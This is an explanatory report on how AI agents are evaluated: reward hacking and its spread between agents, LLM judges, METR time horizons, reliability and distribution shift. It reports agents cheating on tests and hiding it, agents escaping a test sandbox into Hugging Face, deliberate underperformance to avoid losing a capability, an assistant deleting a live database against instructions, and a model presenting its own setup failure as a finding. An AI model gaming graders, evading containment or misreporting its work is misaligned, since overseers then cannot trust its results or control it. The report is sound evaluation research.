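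Agents that share a workspace can pick up cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

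Emptying the record did not remove the effect either. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. So an evaluator who wants independent attempts has to clear the agents' own memory as well as the shared files. Vaid's instructions put unusual weight on the visible tests, so the 33% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in general.

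### Models as judges

Live services rarely have a stored right answer to check an agent's work against, so many have another AI model read the transcript and decide whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this practice on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini handled 90 airline and retail tasks under various conditions, producing 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's conventional grader compared the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the transcripts.

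When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the grader failed, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement.

To find out which was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. Im estimated from these labels that the judge wrongly passed the agent's handling of the task in 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed it in 1.8%. The benchmark's grader wrongly passed 7.0% and wrongly failed 11.2%.

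The labellers found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. They also found 55 in which it had done everything right. Im tried several judges on these, with and without the policy document:

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
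| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| The benchmark's grader | 0 | 9 |
| A check for unexpected changes | 0 | 2 |

The polite, smooth conversations probably made the agents' work look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, still missed more than half of the forbidden changes. When given the policy, it caught them all but also marked most of the correct work as failing.

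The last row of the table shows results for a simple program that only checks whether the database changed when it shouldn't have, or stayed the same when it should have changed. It caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model. But someone has to specify the expected answer for each type of request in advance. The program also can't tell whether a change was the right one, so it missed 25 conversations in which the agent was supposed to change something but changed the wrong thing or made the change at the wrong time.

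The agents and most of the judges in this study are old models, so the error rates may not apply to current ones. Eleven cases is also a very small sample, and the two labellers were Im and a colleague. They agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy only 65% of the time at first, and 74% after discussing the criteria. Some of the judges' difficulty may come from policies that people can't apply consistently either.

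### How often agents game the grader

An agent games the grader when it gets credit without doing the task as intended. Researchers also call this reward hacking. An agent can do this without trying to deceive anyone. Agents differ greatly in how often they do it.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model behaves.

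Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Deleting the file was bad work, but it isn't a way to pass a coding benchmark. A rate of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that 62.8% of the model's successes on other benchmarks are false. Nor does Astra's rate of 0.8% show that nearly all of its successes are genuine, because it could still benefit from weak tests or remembered answers without doing anything that Gray Swan would count as cheating.

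The UK government's AI Security Institute looked at cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If every attempt by Sol had succeeded, and Sol would otherwise have failed those runs, cheating would have added 12.6 points to its score. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but the two sets of tests are too different to show an improvement.

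### Repairs and what they leave open

The most direct repair is to keep the grader and its answers in a separate environment and run the grader after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't read the answers or alter the grader. Evaluators can also clear the system between attempts and use new inputs for each timed run. Together these measures would fix most of the faults that Shao and colleagues found in AutoLab. But they wouldn't strengthen a weak test or stop an agent from using a public solution. Blocking internet access would help with public solutions, but an agent might need the internet for the kind of work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

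The isolation also has to keep agents from getting out. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test's controlled environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts.

New tasks that are kept secret make contamination much less likely. OpenAI recommends having experts write new tasks privately, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason. But outsiders can't check secret tasks, so users have to trust the benchmark's makers to have found the mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench because they could read the descriptions, tests and reference solutions. New tasks can also repeat an old fault in how the test is set up, and even a secret test becomes less useful if developers repeatedly optimise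 a system against it.

Reviewing transcripts can reveal cheating that a score doesn't show. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. But the rationales often present the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable, since models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests often did not disclose it. The institute uses another AI model to review its transcripts and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer can miss cases.

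Some shortcuts are hard to spot in a transcript. In another test Shao and colleagues built, an agent had to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that assumed this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. Researchers often make assumptions about order in this kind of analysis, so a reviewer would have to know how the data were generated to see the problem.

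One way to count cheating more reliably is to plant shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, and no person or model has to recognise the cheating. But this method only counts the use of planted shortcuts, and an agent that ignores those might still find one that nobody knew about.

Audits can find such unknown faults. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or grader change, since a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed. Auditing CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the checklist reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

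The faults an audit finds depend on which tasks the auditors review. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and the company kept 500, but at least 82 of those were faulty. The later audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. This helped it find tests that reject correct work, but the sample would rarely include tests that accept wrong work, because models pass those easily. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI ran a filter over the whole benchmark, but engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks it flagged, so the 30% doesn't include any broken tasks the filter missed.

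## How long, and how reliably, can an agent work according to the tests?

Even when the tasks and the grader are sound, a percentage score can be hard to interpret because it doesn't show how long the tasks are. An agent that solves 80% of ten-minute repairs gets the same score as one that solves 80% of week-long projects. METR, the evaluation organisation that had maintainers review AI-written patches, therefore converts agents' results into a length of time. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent's estimated success rate is a chosen percentage, usually 50%.

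### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people doing the tasks it gives to agents. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years' experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade the results.

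METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded at it. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

Next, METR staff adjust the agent's harness on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set. AI models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have gamed the grader, and people review those runs and correct the scores.

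Each task now has a length and a success rate, and agents generally succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to this pattern:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* and *b* are the values that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve but estimates difficulty from AI scores, whereas METR bases it on human times.

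Suppose that *h* is 10 hours and *b* is 0.6. The agent then has even odds of success on a 10-hour task, and each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Its chance of success is therefore 35% on a 20-hour task and 65% on a 5-hour one. For an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, the 10-hour task must be halved about 2.3 times, to about 2 hours. For a 99% chance, or odds of 99 to 1, the task can last only about 3 minutes.

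The higher the success rate, the more the answer depends on the slope:

| Success rate | Task length if *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 0.6 | If *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 29 minutes | 47 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 99% | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of some length, the agent would have to pass 299 different tasks of that length without failing. Broken tasks would also distort the result, since one in a hundred is enough to put 99% out of reach. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, but the growth rate doesn't show how long those horizons are now.

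The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. In the example above, the formula gives a 93% chance of success at 30 minutes and 99% at 2 minutes. If AI finds those tasks about equally hard, the two rates should be nearly the same, and the 3-minute figure for 99% success means little.

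Fithian concludes that raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates horizons of 3.6 minutes for a version of GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the easier increase happened between those two models. Some of the growth in that period may therefore look more impressive than it was.

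### How precise the horizons are

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The other 26 times are estimates.

The new set gave the same models different horizons, mostly because of the change of tasks and chance variation between runs:

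| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | On the new tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so growth now looks faster. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means growth rose from about 4.6 times a year to nearly 7 times. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

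To calculate the intervals, METR repeatedly draws a random selection from its tasks and runs, fits the curve again each time, and measures how much the horizon varies. The intervals therefore indicate how far the result might move with a new set of similar tasks. When two models attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks tends to shift both results in the same direction, so the models' order may still be clear even if their intervals overlap.

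The intervals became very wide for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, 4 of them reliably. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks well above that length as well as below it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. But Cotra thinks that solving 14 of the 19 longest tasks is impressive whatever the exact horizon. In January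 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, but by March considered that much too low.

METR's intervals also treat each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the intervals widen by 14% when they include uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of the average, raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then be about 4 hours or 23 hours.

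The estimate of the doubling time is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are off by the same factor, all the horizons are off by that factor too, and their growth rate is unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

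### Horizons of a working week

In November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks with a new set, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, that length grows tenfold in a year.

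Strong models can still fail some of the additional tasks, which helps with the problem that made the estimate for Opus 4.6 so vague. But most of the human times are again estimates, because a week-long task is expensive to time and METR would ideally pay several people to do each one. The finding that models keep improving quickly is therefore better supported than the figure of one week. That figure also applies to tasks with a checkable answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on the judgment tasks in the same update. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates far shorter horizons for work that AI companies' own staff delegate.

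The measure may stop making sense for still longer tasks. METR wants tasks that nobody could easily split up, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But Cotra points out that very long projects can usually be split up. Several people can build different parts of a month-long software project at once, though it would be absurd to give each line of a one-hour bug fix to a different person. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months and require understanding the whole project.

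### Task length is not running time

The ten hours in a ten-hour horizon are the time a person needs for a task, and they indicate how hard the task is. METR says explicitly that they don't mean an agent can work unattended for ten hours, though many people read them that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a ten-hour task in two hours. An agent might also run for ten hours without achieving anything.

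The contractors in METR's comparison, like the agents, start without knowing the codebase or its history, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

Someone who gives an agent a stream of tasks at its 50% horizon and leaves it to work alone should expect half the results to be wrong. The horizon doesn't show whether the agent fails the same tasks every time, how much harm the failures do, or whether anyone would notice them.

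### Succeeding every time

The τ-bench paper (2024) used a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. This measure distinguishes an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task from one that always solves the same 80% of tasks.

For the agent with an 80% chance on every task, pass^8 is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The other agent succeeds every time on four-fifths of the tasks and never on the rest, so its pass^8 is 80%. These are the lowest and highest possible values for an agent that averages 80%. Evaluators therefore can't work out pass^8 from the average and have to run each task several times.

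A measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The first agent's pass@8 is above 99.99%, and the second's is still 80%. A programmer who can run eight attempts and has a good test to find one that works would prefer the first agent. A company that expects eight customers to make the same request would prefer the second agent, at least for requests that agent can handle.

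If the eight tasks are all different and arrive at random, each agent has a 17% chance of completing them all. The second agent is easier to manage because, with some experience, people can learn which tasks it always fails and stop giving it those. This only works if those tasks have something in common that people can recognise in advance.

Real agents are somewhere between the two. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate was 50% and its pass^8 was about 33%. But METR normally runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task has a 53% chance of passing all six runs. With more runs, GPT-5 would probably have failed occasionally on some of the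 tasks it "always" solved.

### Repeated runs and altered conditions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because earlier reviewers had found errors in them.

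The researchers ran every task five times. They measured each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. This equals 1 when all the runs have the same outcome and 0 when half of them succeed. With enough runs, an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task would score 0.36, and one that always solves the same 80% of tasks would score 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

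Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how it chooses words. The outcomes still varied because of small differences in how computers round numbers and in how busy the servers were, so a user who repeats a request exactly can get a different result.

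The team also made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the names and formats of data, and had a model reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. Most agents coped well with the failing tools and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. This matters for real use because customers word the same request in many ways, while a benchmark usually has one wording per task.

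Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness to such changes, and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence into one reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose much more. One debatable choice is that two-ninths of the score depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money in each run. An auditor may care about that, but many users only want the right result. The low consistency of outcomes is stronger evidence than the combined score that reliability remains a problem.

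The study used one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might have made the agents more consistent. The models it tested also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that solved nearly every task would have to be consistent, so rising capability alone could eventually solve part of the problem, though it had not done so for the models in this study.

### Failures that look like successes

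Consistency can also be misleading, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each model, it compared the share of runs in which the model submitted a patch with the share in which the patch passed the tests. It calls a task a silent failure if the model submitted a patch in all five runs and none of the patches passed.

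| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Silent failures (of 50 tasks) | Share of unsuccessful runs from silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 finished its runs most often of the four and Gemini least often. Gemini's failures were also easier to see. On one task it repeated the same search commands until it ran out of steps and never submitted anything. GPT-5's failed runs ended normally with a plausible patch, so a manager who checked only whether the agent finished would miss them.

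In one of the silent failures, a Python library for astronomy converted one kind of data to another type when users added it to a table. According to Mehta, the right fix was to remove the conversion, which took four lines. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future. It made the same choice in all five runs, each of which took 30 to 50 steps. GPT-5 made that choice in about seven steps.

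These agents were much closer to the agent that always solves the same tasks than to the agent with an equal chance on every task. Claude solved 27 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, so its pass^5 was 54%. With a 65% chance on every task, its pass^5 would have been about 12%. Rabanser and colleagues found lower consistency on other kinds of work, so the pattern may be specific to these coding tasks or to Mehta's harness.

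Running the agent again and comparing the answers doesn't catch this kind of failure, because the answers agree. Mehta tried two changes to the instructions. Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing moved GPT-5's success rate from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first left its success rate almost unchanged at 44.0%, but reduced its silent failures from 19 tasks to 16. Silent failures tended to come from shorter runs, but the correlation (−0.26) was too weak to identify bad patches by run length.

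Some of the silent failures may not be failures, because some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct work. If an agent wrote the same correct patch five times and failed such a test each time, the result would count as a silent failure. All four models failed eight of Mehta's 50 tasks in every run, and faulty tests could explain some of these failures. They can't explain all 19 of GPT-5's failures, because other models solved at least 11 of those tasks. But the rates of 68% and 80% are probably too high.

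Mehta also measured whether agents notice when there is nothing to do. On 10 tasks, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started, then gave the agent the original bug report. Each model still edited the correct code in 60–90% of its runs. The bug report was misleading, but people at work often report problems that a colleague has already fixed, and a careful programmer would try to reproduce the bug before changing anything.

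### When people can leave an agent alone

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more independently it works. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to a programmer who reviews each suggestion, but if it answers customers directly, every failure reaches a customer.

Whether someone should check a result depends on what the check costs, how likely the result is to be wrong, and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a check costs $10 and always finds a mistake. If 20% of the results are wrong, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $50. Now suppose the agent does 100 tasks, gets 20 wrong, and marks 25 results as doubtful, including 18 of the wrong ones. Only 2 of the other 75 are wrong, or 2.7%. People can check the 25 and skip the other 75 unless a mistake would cost more than about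 $375. This reduces the number of checks from 100 to 25, even though the agent's success rate is still 80%.

An agent's confidence is useful in this way only if it is higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination. They distinguish it from calibration, which means, for example, that results with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check.

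Each agent rated its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, so a user can increasingly trust these ratings to show how often an agent is right overall. But the user can't always rely on them to tell which answers are right. Discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

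Checking afterwards also doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They report safety separately from their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that works safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

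In the τ-bench runs, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But 26 tasks with five runs each are too few to show that serious errors are rare enough to accept. If a mistake costs $1 million and happens once in 10,000 tasks, it adds an average of $100 to the cost of each task, and most test sets would not include an example. A company can reduce that risk without knowing the exact rate by keeping backups and requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes data or makes a large payment.

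## Does a high score carry over to work unlike the test?

Repeating a benchmark's tasks shows how consistently an agent performs on them. A company that buys the agent will give it other tasks, often under other conditions. Researchers call this difference between test and use "distribution shift". Even if the benchmark's tasks and grader have no faults, distribution shift can make an agent much less successful at work than its score suggests, and occasionally more successful.

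### A different mix of tasks

The simplest shift is a change in how common each type of task is. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of well-specified tasks, which state exactly what to produce, and on 40% of open-ended tasks, which leave some of that for the agent to decide. On a benchmark with 80% well-specified tasks and 20% open-ended ones, it scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

At a company where 30% of the work is well-specified and 70% is open-ended, its success rate is

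0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

The agent is the same in both places. A change of mix can also reverse a ranking, as it does here when agent B is worse at well-specified tasks but better at open-ended ones:

| Agent | Well-specified | Open-ended | Benchmark (80/20) | Company (30/70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 76% | 66% |

Similarly, when Lee split the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject, GPT-6 Astra, the overall leader, scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

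If a benchmark's makers publish a success rate for each type of task, a company can count its own tasks and do this calculation itself, but not for types of task the benchmark lacks. Suppose a quarter of a company's work consists of untested types of task, and the agent succeeds on 80% of the rest. The agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 60%, if it fails all the untested work, to 85%, if it does all of it correctly.

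### Vaguer goals, missing context and a changing workplace

The calculation also assumes that an agent succeeds on each type of task as often at work as it did in the test, which may be too optimistic. The maker of a good benchmark writes out everything the grader will check, but a manager may ask for a report on last quarter's sales and realise only on reading it that the figures should exclude returned goods. A benchmark also puts the relevant files where the agent can find them, while at work the reason a program treats one customer differently may exist only in an old email or an engineer's memory. Files in a test usually change only when the agent changes them, but at work colleagues edit shared code and websites change their layouts.

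METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. In METR's original time-horizon study, agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones.

Some differences make work easier for the agent than the test. At work it may be able to ask what a request means or try again after a colleague's comments, and many benchmarks allow neither.

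### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both the models and the people found tests of agents easier to recognise than tests of chatbots.

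Recognising a test matters here only if the model then acts differently. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents about what would happen afterwards. It got 99% of the answers right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they stated that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove its arithmetic ability. The researchers had planted the reason to do badly, so the experiment shows that a model can deliberately do badly but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

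Recognising a test probably changes scores on most capability benchmarks less than the other effects do. A model can't gain a skill by noticing that it is in a test, though it may work more carefully. Measures of conduct are more likely to mislead, because a model that avoids forbidden shortcuts when it recognises a test may still take them at work. An evaluator can look for this difference by giving the model the same tasks without the signs of a test.

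### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

Work may also have to meet a higher standard than the grader's. When a programmer proposes a change to a shared project, a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. Maintainers want the code to work, but also to be readable, follow the project's conventions and come with documentation.

METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. In its 2025 study *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the tests the projects' programmers had written. None of the passing attempts that reviewers examined was ready to merge without more work.

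In METR's later review, four maintainers judged 296 AI-written patches from newer agents. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them judge 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

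An agent whose patch was rejected might still be able to do the job. A human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and send a better version, and METR didn't give the agents that chance. Better instructions might also prevent some of the faults, such as missing documentation. But an agent that needs a maintainer's comments to fix its patch hasn't done the work alone.

### Work to an employer's standard

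In October 2026, Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI tested six models on five categories of work that the organisation's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results against the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

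Every one of the outputs would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it, despite the 65% score. To see how this can happen, suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently. It would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and some are harder than others, but the example shows why a model could improve for a long time without being able to do a task alone, then gain that ability quite suddenly.

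The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. Neither error would crash a program, and a person who didn't know the work well might have missed the mistake in the experiment.

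The average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI had removed from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the task had counted as a sixth category with full marks, the leaders' average would have been about 71%. When evaluators drop each task that models master, the average can stay low even as models take over more of the work.

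Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and the models might do better or worse at another employer's work. The result still held in Hong's November update, which included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

A reader's comment under the October article by Hong and colleagues compares it with the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The comment's figures date from the benchmark's launch in 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably (6 of 240) and GPT-5 completed 1.7% (4). About 46% of the failures were work below a professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or unusable files. According to the comment, GPT-5 scored 57–58% on a set of cognitive tests in ten areas. A model could therefore score above 50% on broad tests of ability and still complete almost none of the freelance projects. Models have improved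 so much since then that these completion rates don't show what current agents can do.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Developers have an obvious reason to expect agents to do better at work that a program can check than at work that it can't. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick, reliable way to recognise success. Newsroom America explains that the method has brought large gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Benchmark makers also need to recognise success, so their tasks tend to come from the same kinds of work that developers can train on.

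In November 2026, METR tested whether high scores carry over to tasks that depend on judgment. Kinniment and colleagues included these tasks in the update that extended METR's time horizons to about a week. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

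These results fit the pattern in Epoch AI's tests, but the finding that no designs were useful calls for caution. If 10% of the models' designs were useful in the long run, a sample of 30 would still have a 4% chance of containing none. The researchers who judged the designs also know exactly what METR needs, and an outside expert without that knowledge might have failed as well. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Newsroom America quotes, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

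### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The tests at Epoch AI and METR used tasks prepared for testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) instead describes a study of requests that the company's researchers made to coding agents during their work. An AI classifier read the records of each session, estimated how long the task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths.

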